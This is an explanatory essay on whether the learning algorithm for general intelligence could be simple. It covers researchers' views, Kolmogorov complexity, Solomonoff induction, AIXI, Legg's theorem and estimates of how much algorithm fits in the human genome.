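# Is the learning algorithm for general intelligence simple, and how much of cognition do current AI methods already cover?

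## The claim and the steps for judging it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with the full range of human mental abilities. Researchers disagree about how much of that range the large AI models of 2026 already have, and about what the rest would require. Some think that current methods cover most cognitive abilities and that researchers can close the remaining gaps, because the missing pieces of the algorithm are not very complicated. Others think only scale is missing, meaning more parameters, data and computation. A third group expects the missing part to be large and complicated.

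Some of the disagreement is about the definition of AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, counts a system as AGI only if it has every human cognitive capability, up to the level of Einstein or Mozart. His critic Marcus (2026) accepts the same definition in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that language models became general years ago, because users can ask them for an open-ended set of things. Most of the disagreement, though, is about which mechanisms general intelligence requires.

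### What goes into a current model

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights. Nearly all use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that lets each position in a text use information from the positions before it. Before training, the weights are random and the network produces gibberish.

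In pre-training, the first stage, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that follows, so it is one bit for a probability of a half, two bits for a quarter, and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Musser explains that this narrow task produces broad abilities because good predictions require grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

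Next, people and, increasingly, other AI models rate the network's answers, and developers train it to give answers like the highly rated ones. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks with a checkable outcome, such as a competition problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. Training then makes whatever led to success more likely. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, compares this stage to a gym.

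After that the weights stop changing. Hassabis said in New Delhi in February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). A frozen model can still adapt to its context, the text it is given at that moment, which is called in-context learning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel an early example in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Someone types in a list of house sizes and prices, and the model continues the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it has never seen. The results of in-context learning disappear with the context unless the surrounding software, called the harness, saves notes.

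The learning algorithm and the trained model are different things, and people often talk about one while measuring the other. The learning algorithm is the procedure, which includes the architecture, the prediction task, the reward and the update rule. The trained model is what that procedure produces. John Carmack, the programmer of *Doom*, who now runs an AGI start-up called Keen Technologies, drew the contrast in early 2023 in Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*. He said the core source code of a system like GPT-3 runs to thousands of lines. Five thousand lines of forty characters each would take up about 200 kilobytes. Carmack gave a round figure of 160 billion for the model's weights, which at two bytes each would take up 320 gigabytes, more than a million times as much.

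Those 320 gigabytes don't measure the size of the algorithm, so they can't show that intelligence needs a complicated one. We also can't safely conclude from the 200 kilobytes of code that a simple algorithm is enough, because the code relies on a large software framework, as Carmack says, and does nothing without the training text.

### Three statements inside the claim

The view that a few simple additions will complete current AI combines three statements. The first, *coverage*, is that current methods already produce most cognitive abilities. The second, *simplicity*, is that the ingredients still missing from the learning algorithm are simple. The third, *closure*, is that researchers can close the gaps because those ingredients are simple.

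Suppose a system passes eighteen of the twenty abilities on a checklist, failing only long-term memory and planning over months. The coverage claim then holds, at ninety per cent. If one memory mechanism of a few hundred lines would fix both failures, the simplicity claim holds too. If the fix requires forty mechanisms, each of which works only when it is tuned to the other thirty-nine, the simplicity claim fails even though the coverage claim still holds.

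Conversely, a system might pass only four of the twenty items because it lacks one short ingredient on which the other sixteen depend. Carmack held a similar view in 2023. He thought that no machine could yet act like a mouse or a cat, let alone a person, but that perhaps half a dozen insights separated the field from the equivalent of a biological agent.

Closure needs separate evidence, because something simple can still be slow to run or slow to find. Natural selection can be stated in a sentence or two, and it produced human intelligence. *AI-GAs* (2019) uses this as a precedent for its proposal to have algorithms search for AI designs. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. Newton's law of gravitation is also simple, but it took a long time to find. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and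 Deep Learning*, notes that people had watched the planets since antiquity before Newton explained their motions and the tides with that one law.

Gaps can also close without any simple ingredient. Patel pointed out to Amodei that companies now build training environments to teach models particular tools, such as the workplace messaging program Slack. If a gap closes because companies build many such environments, the closure statement is right about the outcome but wrong about the cause.

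### Who expects what

Amodei is the most prominent defender of the view that scale suffices. He wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, and he told Patel early in 2026 that he still believes it. The document lists seven things that he thinks matter far more than clever new methods: raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable.

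Amodei's main evidence is that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of mostly literary text, did not generalize to other kinds of writing, while GPT-2, trained on a broad range of internet text, began to. He expects reinforcement learning to repeat this pattern as it spreads from competition mathematics to code and many other tasks. He says performance with reinforcement learning already rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds roughly the same amount.

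Amodei granted that models need trillions of tokens, while no person hears trillions of words. He thought the comparison was misleading, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already organised, whereas a model starts from random weights. In his view, pre-training therefore has to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood. Patel raised an objection, paraphrased from the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, that a system with the true core of human learning would not need purpose-built environments to learn a spreadsheet program. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to give models breadth, not to cover each skill. If he is right, models will do well with software that no training environment contained, which outsiders could check.

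He says that training and in-context learning together "may just be enough", but that there may be gaps. He is least sure about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, in which a model acquires lasting knowledge after release, so this position leaves open the possibility that models will need it.

Hassabis leans towards the view that a few ingredients are missing. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and he named the likely areas as continual learning, better memory, contexts that store only what matters, and longer-range planning. He thinks large models will be part of the final system and is unsure only whether they will be all of it. Even one breakthrough could be complicated,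 however, so needing only a few would not make the algorithm simple. Carmack is more specific. He expects the program for AGI to take a few tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write, and he put the chance of clear signs of it by 2030 at about 60 per cent. In 2025 he was still at the research stage, and the half-dozen insights had not all been found. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes his work at that point with a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick.

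Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in February that it was five to eight. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻, reports that by October his forecast was two to three years, and attributes the latest change partly to progress at his drug-discovery company. It also says that in April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck, which is closer to Amodei's position than to his own in January. Marcus, writing before the October forecast, sided with Hassabis's January position and ruled out AGI this decade. These dates are weak evidence of what AI still lacks, since a forecaster can shorten a timeline without having learned anything about that.

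Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the classic case that intelligence is intricate. His "Society of Mind" theory treats it as the joint work of a great many different small processes. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote. He pointed to the hundreds of regions in the brain, many with their own architecture. Nielsen replies in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that different regions might still grow out of common principles, as the different paths of comets and planets come from one force. His reply is logically sound, but it shows only that simplicity is possible. Nielsen doubts that a program of under a thousand lines will ever achieve general intelligence, and he expects the field to need many simple, powerful ideas. He likes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's estimate that some of the advances might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

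More recently, Roitblat (2025) argued for a similar conclusion. Roitblat says models succeed because people have already done the hard part by choosing the problem, putting it in a form that a language model can handle, designing the architecture and collecting the data, which leaves the machine a comparatively simple calculation. Roitblat also says that no available computational method can solve some problems, above all those that require a new way of seeing the problem. A year later, Amodei told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code. This weakens Roitblat's argument only if the models have also taken over framing the problems from the engineers.

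Some researchers don't fit any of these camps. Joscha Bach and Yann LeCun both reject the claim that current methods already cover much of cognition, but they could easily accept that the learning algorithm is simple. Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, denies that today's systems are general, yet he expects a truly intelligent one to be more compact than a human being and to have read far less. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. He wants an architecture that predicts compressed descriptions of the world instead of words or pixels, and such an architecture need not be intricate.

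### The questions in order

With so many combinations on offer, the order of the questions matters. A careful judge would take them like this:

1. What would count as a simple algorithm? Carmack counts lines of code, Hassabis counts breakthroughs, and a judge who has not chosen a measure beforehand can call almost any result simple.
2. How complicated are the learning algorithms that we know to work? The evidence comes from brains and from the history of machine learning, including what Sutton called the Bitter Lesson, that general methods with more computation tend to beat hand-built knowledge. It belongs ahead of any particular gap, so that the starting estimate does not depend on last month's product launch.
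3. Which abilities belong on the list, and how do current systems score on them?
4. Does a low score reveal a missing ability or a fault in the test? Hassabis remarked in the New Delhi talk, which Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, also covers, that systems with gold medals in the mathematical olympiad can still slip on elementary problems when someone words the question in a certain way.
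5. Does a real gap call for a new algorithm, or would more scale, other data or a better harness close it?
6. If a simple ingredient is missing, how soon would somebody find it?

People often make the mistake of taking the fifth step before the fourth, and waste a lot of effort explaining a gap that may not exist.

### A record for each gap

Claims about gaps are hard to compare, so it helps to write down the same four things about each. The right-hand column below does this for a complaint Patel made to Amodei. Patel said his human video editors learn his taste and his audience over months, while the language models he uses to pick clips from a transcript do not get better at the job in any lasting way.

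| Entry | What to write down | The video-editing complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure | The task, the score, the human score, the model, the harness and the date | Roughly seven out of ten, by Patel's own estimate; no blind scoring and no figure for the editors |
| Rival explanations excluded | Whether missing information, a clumsy interface, a bad prompt or a faulty test could account for the result | None so far. Amodei suggests that a model with full control of a computer could study past edits and question the staff |
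| Response to scale or data | Whether the failure shrinks with larger models, more training or longer contexts | Unclear. Users report worse performance on very long contexts; a possible cause, Amodei says, is training on shorter ones |
| Smallest known remedy | The least change that has removed the failure, and the scale of the trial | None demonstrated. Amodei's candidates include longer contexts, which he regards as engineering and not research |

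Patel may well be right that something basic is missing, but we can't tell from this evidence, because a model that had never seen the earlier edits would fail in the same way as one that couldn't learn from them. An easy next step is to give the model those edits and score the clips blind.

The last entry is for the smallest remedy because any remedy that works puts an upper limit on how complicated the missing ingredient can be. For example, if a notes file fixes the failure, no new learning algorithm was needed. Even if the only known fix is an elaborate new system, a simpler one that nobody has tried may exist, so failed attempts don't set a lower limit, however many there are.

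The record should include the scale of the trial because some ideas bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. A small laboratory that tested such an idea would see a gain of ten per cent, probably within the noise, and could wrongly discard it.

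## What counts as a simple algorithm

Besides Carmack's lines of code and Hassabis's breakthroughs, there are at least three ways to judge whether an algorithm is simple. One is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that does the same job. The others are how hard the algorithm is to understand and how hard it was to discover. The choice of measure matters because a short program can be hard to understand or slow to find.

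### One small language model, measured five ways

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a 200-line Python file that trains a small GPT and generates text with it, using no outside libraries. In *microgpt*, he lists seven parts: a dataset, a tokenizer, a routine that works out how each weight affects the penalty for poor predictions, a network like GPT-2, an optimizer that adjusts the weights, a training loop, and a loop that produces text.

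The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of his post, describes a network with 4,192 weights and a dataset of 32,000 names. Training takes 1,000 steps with one name per step, so it uses about three per cent of the names. The average penalty per character falls from about 4.8 bits, the penalty for guessing blindly among 27 symbols, to about 3.4.

| Measure | The 200-line file | A commercial system |
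|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 200 | Thousands for the core of something like GPT-3, by Carmack's account, and far more with libraries |
| Bits | About 64,000 for the code, 270,000 for the weights and 1.8 million for the names | About 1.6 million for the core code and 2.8 trillion for the weights |
| Separate ideas | Seven parts | The same seven in faster forms, plus human ratings, reinforcement learning and ways to split the work over thousands of chips |
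| Understanding | A programmer can follow every line | Engineers can follow the code, but it doesn't tell them how the weights produce an answer |
| Discovery | About ten years of paring down, after other people had found the parts | Decades of work by many people |

The bit counts are rough estimates that assume forty characters per line, seven characters per name, eight bytes per weight in the small model, and two bytes for each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

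*Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes the comment at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." This is nearly right as a description of pre-training, but large training runs would be impractical without the efficiency. Plain Python manages perhaps ten million simple operations a second, so a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 30 billion years. The comment also doesn't cover the later stages of training, because human ratings and reinforcement learning are additions to the seven ingredients, not faster versions of them.

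Line counts also depend heavily on how much existing code the programmer can use. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits in 280 characters. It is that short because most of the code it runs is in PyTorch, a large software library.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Description length has an exact form, Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program *q* that makes *U* print *x*:

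$$K(x)=\min_q\{\,|q| : U(q)=x\,\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2<sup>1−*k*</sup> can be printed by a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by eleven bits or more. The same measure works for a learning algorithm if *q* is the shortest program that computes the same function.

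The result depends on the choice of *U*, but only up to a constant, because any universal computer can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length. Theorists usually ignore this constant. It may matter a great deal for an eight-kilobyte script, since the interpreter could be longer than the script. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also warns that the choice may matter in practice.

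Nobody can compute *K* in general. The length of any program that prints *x* is an upper limit on *K*, but for a long string, nobody can prove that a much shorter program doesn't exist. The same problem applies to finding the shortest version of a learning algorithm.

### An optimal learner that nobody can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal method of prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits like this:

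1. Take every program that *U* can run and give each one the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far.
3. Add up the weights of the programs that are left. If the observed string is *x*, the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

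4. Predict that the next bit is 1 with probability *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 is the string *x* followed by a 1.

Suppose the observed string is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. A 20-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 30-bit program prints those ten bits and then only ones. The first program is ten bits shorter, so it has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times the weight of the second, and the method predicts that the next bit is 0 with a probability of 99.9 per cent.

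If a program of length *K* generates the true sequence, that program always remains consistent with the data, so *M*(*x*) never falls below 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The total penalty over all predictions is −log<sub>2</sub> *M*(*x*), so it never exceeds *K* bits. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total penalty would be at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence went on.

Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described an agent, now called AIXI, that takes an action in each cycle and receives an observation and a reward in return. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for its action *a<sub>k</sub>* in cycle *k* of a life of *m* cycles:

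$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's, except that each program *q* is now a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations *o* and rewards *r*. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima are a lookahead search, much like a chess program's. At each future step, the sum averages over what the environment might return, and the maximum selects the action with the highest average reward. The arg max on the left gives the action to take now.

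No agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with weights 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. A specialized agent can still beat it in any particular environment. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything. Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

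*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that universal learners of this kind fit easily in 100 lines of Python, given infinite computing power. A very short program can therefore produce behaviour of unlimited variety, so the variety of human thought isn't evidence of a long algorithm.

AIXI doesn't show how complex a learner must be when its time is limited. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end of the game also takes only about a page of code, but it would run far too long to ever make a move. Much of what we call intelligence may consist of shortcuts, and we can't learn from AIXI how many there are. AIXI may not even be simple in any useful sense, since it works by running every possible specialist at once.

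Researchers have built cut-down versions of AIXI, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Fourteen years later, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues wrote that researchers still lacked practical algorithms that scale, and that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. They add that training a huge network to predict varied text can be understood as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method, to which AIXI would add explicit planning. This gives some support to the view that current methods can go far, but they say the arguments are incomplete and inconclusive.

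AIXI's optimality also depends on giving simpler environments more weight. Shane Legg and Hutter use a similar weighting in a related definition of intelligence, and justify it by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. If the tasks people care about don't become rarer as they become more complex, the agent with the best weighted average may not be the best for us.

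### Legg's theorem

Since AIXI is short but can't run, an obvious hope is that something almost as general is short and can. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that there is a limit to this. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read the bits so far and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. His theorem is that a predictor which learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof is short:

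1. Take any computable predictor *p* and build a sequence that contradicts it. The first bit is the opposite of *p*'s first guess, the second bit is the opposite of its guess after seeing the first, and so on. Every guess is wrong.
2. To generate this sequence, a program needs only a copy of *p* and an instruction to flip each guess. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a small constant.
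3. Now suppose that *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The contrary sequence can't be one of them, so its complexity is greater than *n*.
4. It follows that *n* < *K*(*p*) + *c*, so *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

Legg also constructs a predictor of about *n* + 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits that does the job, so the limit is nearly exact.

The theorem covers learning algorithms as well as trained models. Legg's predictors take the whole history as input and have unlimited time, so *p* could train a neural network from scratch before every guess. If we turned Karpathy's file into such a predictor, it would get every bit wrong on some sequence with a complexity of roughly 64,000 bits.

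However, the theorem is about learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity, and a simple learner can still learn a great many complex ones. For example, a program of a few lines can find the shortest repeating block that fits the data and predict that the block will keep repeating. If the data is a random block of a billion bits repeated forever, the program makes no more mistakes after two repetitions. Its predictions then depend on a billion bits of complexity that came from the data. A short training program can produce an enormous model in the same way.

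Legg proves a much stronger result in the same paper, that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for the *n*th bit, apart from a finite stretch at the start. Only sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute need a complex predictor. By the 300th bit, 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. I doubt such sequences matter to anything a person or an AI would have to learn, so I don't count the theorem as evidence against a simple algorithm for general intelligence.

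This short predictor is too slow to be useful in practice. To guess the next bit after seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each. After fifty bits, that comes to about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take 160,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second. Like AIXI, it leaves open whether a short learner can also be fast.

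### No free lunch

A different theorem appears to rule out general learners of any length. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when their scores are averaged over every possible problem. On questions with two possible answers, they all average 50 per cent. Suppose a learner has seen nine of ten yes-or-no answers and must guess the tenth. For each possible world in which the tenth answer is yes, there is another with the same first nine answers in which it is no. If all worlds are equally likely, the first nine answers don't help the learner guess the tenth. People often conclude from such results, called no-free-lunch theorems, that every problem needs its own specially designed learner.

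The usual reply is that real data have a lot of structure, whereas nearly all possible worlds are noise that no program can compress. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks suit that structure. In one experiment, they turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image and gave the images to a network designed for photographs. The network predicted well even though the images had no meaningful spatial layout, and a preference for simple solutions accounted for almost all of its success.

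They also measured the probabilities that versions of GPT-3 gave to number sequences. Each sequence came from a small formula, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, roughly as in Solomonoff's weighting, and this preference for simple sequences was stronger in larger models. Copies of GPT-2 with random weights, which had seen no text, also produced simple ten-bit sequences far more often than complex ones. So although GPT-3 could have acquired some of its preference from human text, at least some comes from the architecture and the way developers set the starting weights.

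The experiments used old models and very simple patterns, so they support only the modest conclusion that a learner doesn't need a special design for every subject. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers do a bounded amount of computation on each input, which keeps them from running many short algorithms that would generalise well.

It is still unclear how many assumptions a general learner needs. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) describe the search for AGI as a search for the right inductive biases, the assumptions a learner makes before it sees data. More assumptions make learning faster but reduce the range of problems the learner can solve. George and colleagues take the brain as proof that a workable compromise exists. Salamon and colleagues argue that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have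 some regularity in common. Neither argument shows whether a few assumptions are enough.

### Two earlier verdicts

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen leans towards a simple algorithm for intelligence, mainly because optimists try more things and so discover more. That is a reason to look for a simple algorithm, but it isn't evidence that one exists. He doubts that a thousand lines of a language such as Python, C or Lisp will be enough, and he doesn't expect an easily described neural network to achieve intelligence either. He still recommends that researchers act as though such a short program existed, since the search may teach them how to write a longer one.

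It isn't clear how to settle a bet on this. Suppose a vastly larger system built from Karpathy's seven parts matched human intelligence. Nielsen would be wrong if we counted only the 200 lines, but probably right if we also counted the later training stages and the code that spreads the work over thousands of chips. He wrote of a program that "implements" artificial intelligence, which I think favours the longer count.

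Salamon and colleagues asked how well people could understand intelligence, rather than how long its algorithm is. They call intelligence intelligible if efficient algorithms for it follow from a few general principles, as in physics, and unintelligible if those algorithms have to be a collection of special tricks. They start from a joke by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects".

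Salamon and colleagues cited three pieces of evidence for intelligibility, which were the 100-line universal learners, the correlation between brain size and intelligence within and across species, and the separate evolution of complex learning in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. If adding more of the same tissue could raise intelligence, each increase did not require a new mechanism. As evidence against intelligibility, they noted that people are much better at seeing and navigating than at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specific skills evolved more easily than general ones. AI research had also advanced partly through special tricks such as Google's PageRank. They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility, and called this conclusion extremely preliminary.

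They expected an intelligible AI to arrive with little warning through a conceptual breakthrough, and an unintelligible one to arrive gradually as a black box. Large language models combine features of both. Their training code is short and rests on a few general principles, but progress has relied heavily on more hardware, and the trained models are largely black boxes. A single scale of intelligibility can't describe that combination, which is a good reason to treat the length of the learning algorithm separately from how well we understand what it produces.

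### The definition

From here on, a learning algorithm counts as simple if people could write it in at most 50,000 lines of an ordinary programming language and run it with the hardware and data available to a large laboratory. Standard numerical routines, such as matrix multiplication, don't count toward the limit. The limit is a generous reading of Carmack's "few tens of thousands of lines". At forty characters a line, it comes to 16 million bits, so we can compare the algorithm's size with the human genome's.

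The algorithm's length excludes the weights and text that people wrote for other purposes, because the learner gets these from training. It includes hand-written rules, reward functions and purpose-built training environments, because otherwise a developer could move all the complexity into them and still call the algorithm simple. If a company needed 500 training environments of 200 lines each to make a model generally capable, those alone would come to 100,000 lines, twice the limit.

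A missing *ingredient* counts as simple if it takes at most about a thousand lines of code and works without retuning everything else. The simplicity claim holds if half a dozen such ingredients (again Carmack's figure) would complete the algorithm. Forty mechanisms of 500 lines each would add only 20,000 lines, but they wouldn't meet this standard because there are too many and each depends on the rest. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, so a result close to one of them shouldn't decide the question. The time it takes to find an ingredient doesn't affect whether it counts as simple.

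## How much algorithm fits in the human genome

The human brain is the one system that nearly everyone accepts as generally intelligent. People inherit a genome of about 3 billion base pairs rather than the brain's finished wiring. Each base pair has four possible values, so it takes two bits to record. The whole genome is therefore about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, including the instructions for the rest of the body. If a learner as good as a human child can grow from 750 megabytes, its learning algorithm may not be very long.

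That is still 375 times the 16 million bits allowed for a simple algorithm, so people who use this argument usually try to show that the relevant part of the genome is much smaller.

### Turing's child machine

Before anyone knew the structure of DNA, Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. He cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits and preferred the low end. He said he would be surprised if the machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could write a billion digits in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

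Turing wanted a faster method and suggested writing a program for a child's mind, then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The child machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material and changes to it to mutations, while the experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection. Turing expected this to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

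Turing's billion bits describe an adult mind, so they correspond to a model's trained weights. GPT-3's weights take up 2,800 times as many bits, although nobody has shown that it needs that many. Turing gave no figure for the child program. He hoped it would be small, but he left open whether it should include a complete system of logic.

### Smaller estimates

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen starts from the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain, so he assumes for the sake of argument that half does. Those 125 million bits contain about as much information as 25 million words of English, or thirty King James Bibles. He thinks a group of specialists could understand that much between them.

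Describing the brain's wiring would take far more information than the genome holds. Nielsen allows ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections, which gives about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times his genetic figure. *Lost in translation* more cautiously counts one bit per connection and compares the total with the whole genome, but the wiring is still about 17,000 times larger. On either estimate, the genome can't list the connections and must contain rules for growing them.

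The chimpanzee comparison is a poor measure of the whole algorithm, because Nielsen's 125 million bits cover only the differences from an ape that already learns very well. He admits that the key to intelligence may be in what the two species share, but guesses that the most interesting principles are in the differences.

The count of differences is also uncertain. According to *What makes us human*, about 35 million are changes to single letters, and insertions and deletions account for roughly 90 million base pairs. A duplicated stretch of 10,000 letters adds 10,000 to the total, although one short instruction could describe it. On the other hand, *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome doesn't align one to one with the others. That would be at least 375 million base pairs, though some of the mismatch arises because repetitive DNA is hard to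 align.

Other estimates start from the whole genome. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, as quoted in a Slashdot comment (2010), compresses the genome to 50 million bytes by removing redundancy, assigns half of that to the brain, and equates that half with a million lines of code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a 2011 debate that at least 90 per cent of the genome is junk and that the brain is simpler than Windows Vista. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* quotes and criticises his argument.

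| What the figure describes | Bits | Multiple of the 50,000-line limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's share of the human–chimpanzee difference | 125 million | 8 |
| Kurzweil's estimate for the brain | 200 million | 12.5 |
| A tenth of the genome, Yudkowsky's upper limit | 600 million | 37.5 |
| The whole genome | 6 billion | 375 |
| GPT-3's weights | 2.8 trillion | 175,000 |
| The brain's connections, by Nielsen's estimate | 70 quadrillion | 4.4 billion |

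None of the genetic estimates is below the limit. Kurzweil's exceeds it by more than the table shows, because he counts compressed bytes and the limit applies to uncompressed source code. If source code compresses to a quarter of its size, his 25 million bytes correspond to 2.5 million lines of forty characters, which is fifty times the limit.

Comparisons with commercial software don't help much. Windows Vista is usually estimated at about 50 million lines of code, which at forty characters per line is more than twice the size of the genome. But a reader's comment under *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* describes a research project that aimed to do the work of Windows, Office, a browser and an email program in about 20,000 lines. The size of Windows may therefore reflect how companies write software more than how much code the job needs.

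### Growing a large network from a small one

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, used the term "genomic bottleneck" for the compression of a brain's wiring into a much smaller genome. He and three colleagues later tested how far such compression could go in artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), they used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, a bit like the molecular markers that guide growing nerve fibres. The small network took the labels of two neurons as input and returned the strength of the connection between them.

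The training went in rounds:

1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's imperfect copy, and start the next round from there.

After the last round, Shuvaev and colleagues tested the regenerated large network before training it further. They called the result its innate performance.

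| Task | Weights and biases in the large network | Compression | Innate performance | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| The same | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained level | – |
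| Making a simulated cheetah run | – | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | – |

The two recognition networks score about 10 per cent with random weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, its score fell to that level. So the small network had captured how the weights were arranged, as well as their typical sizes.

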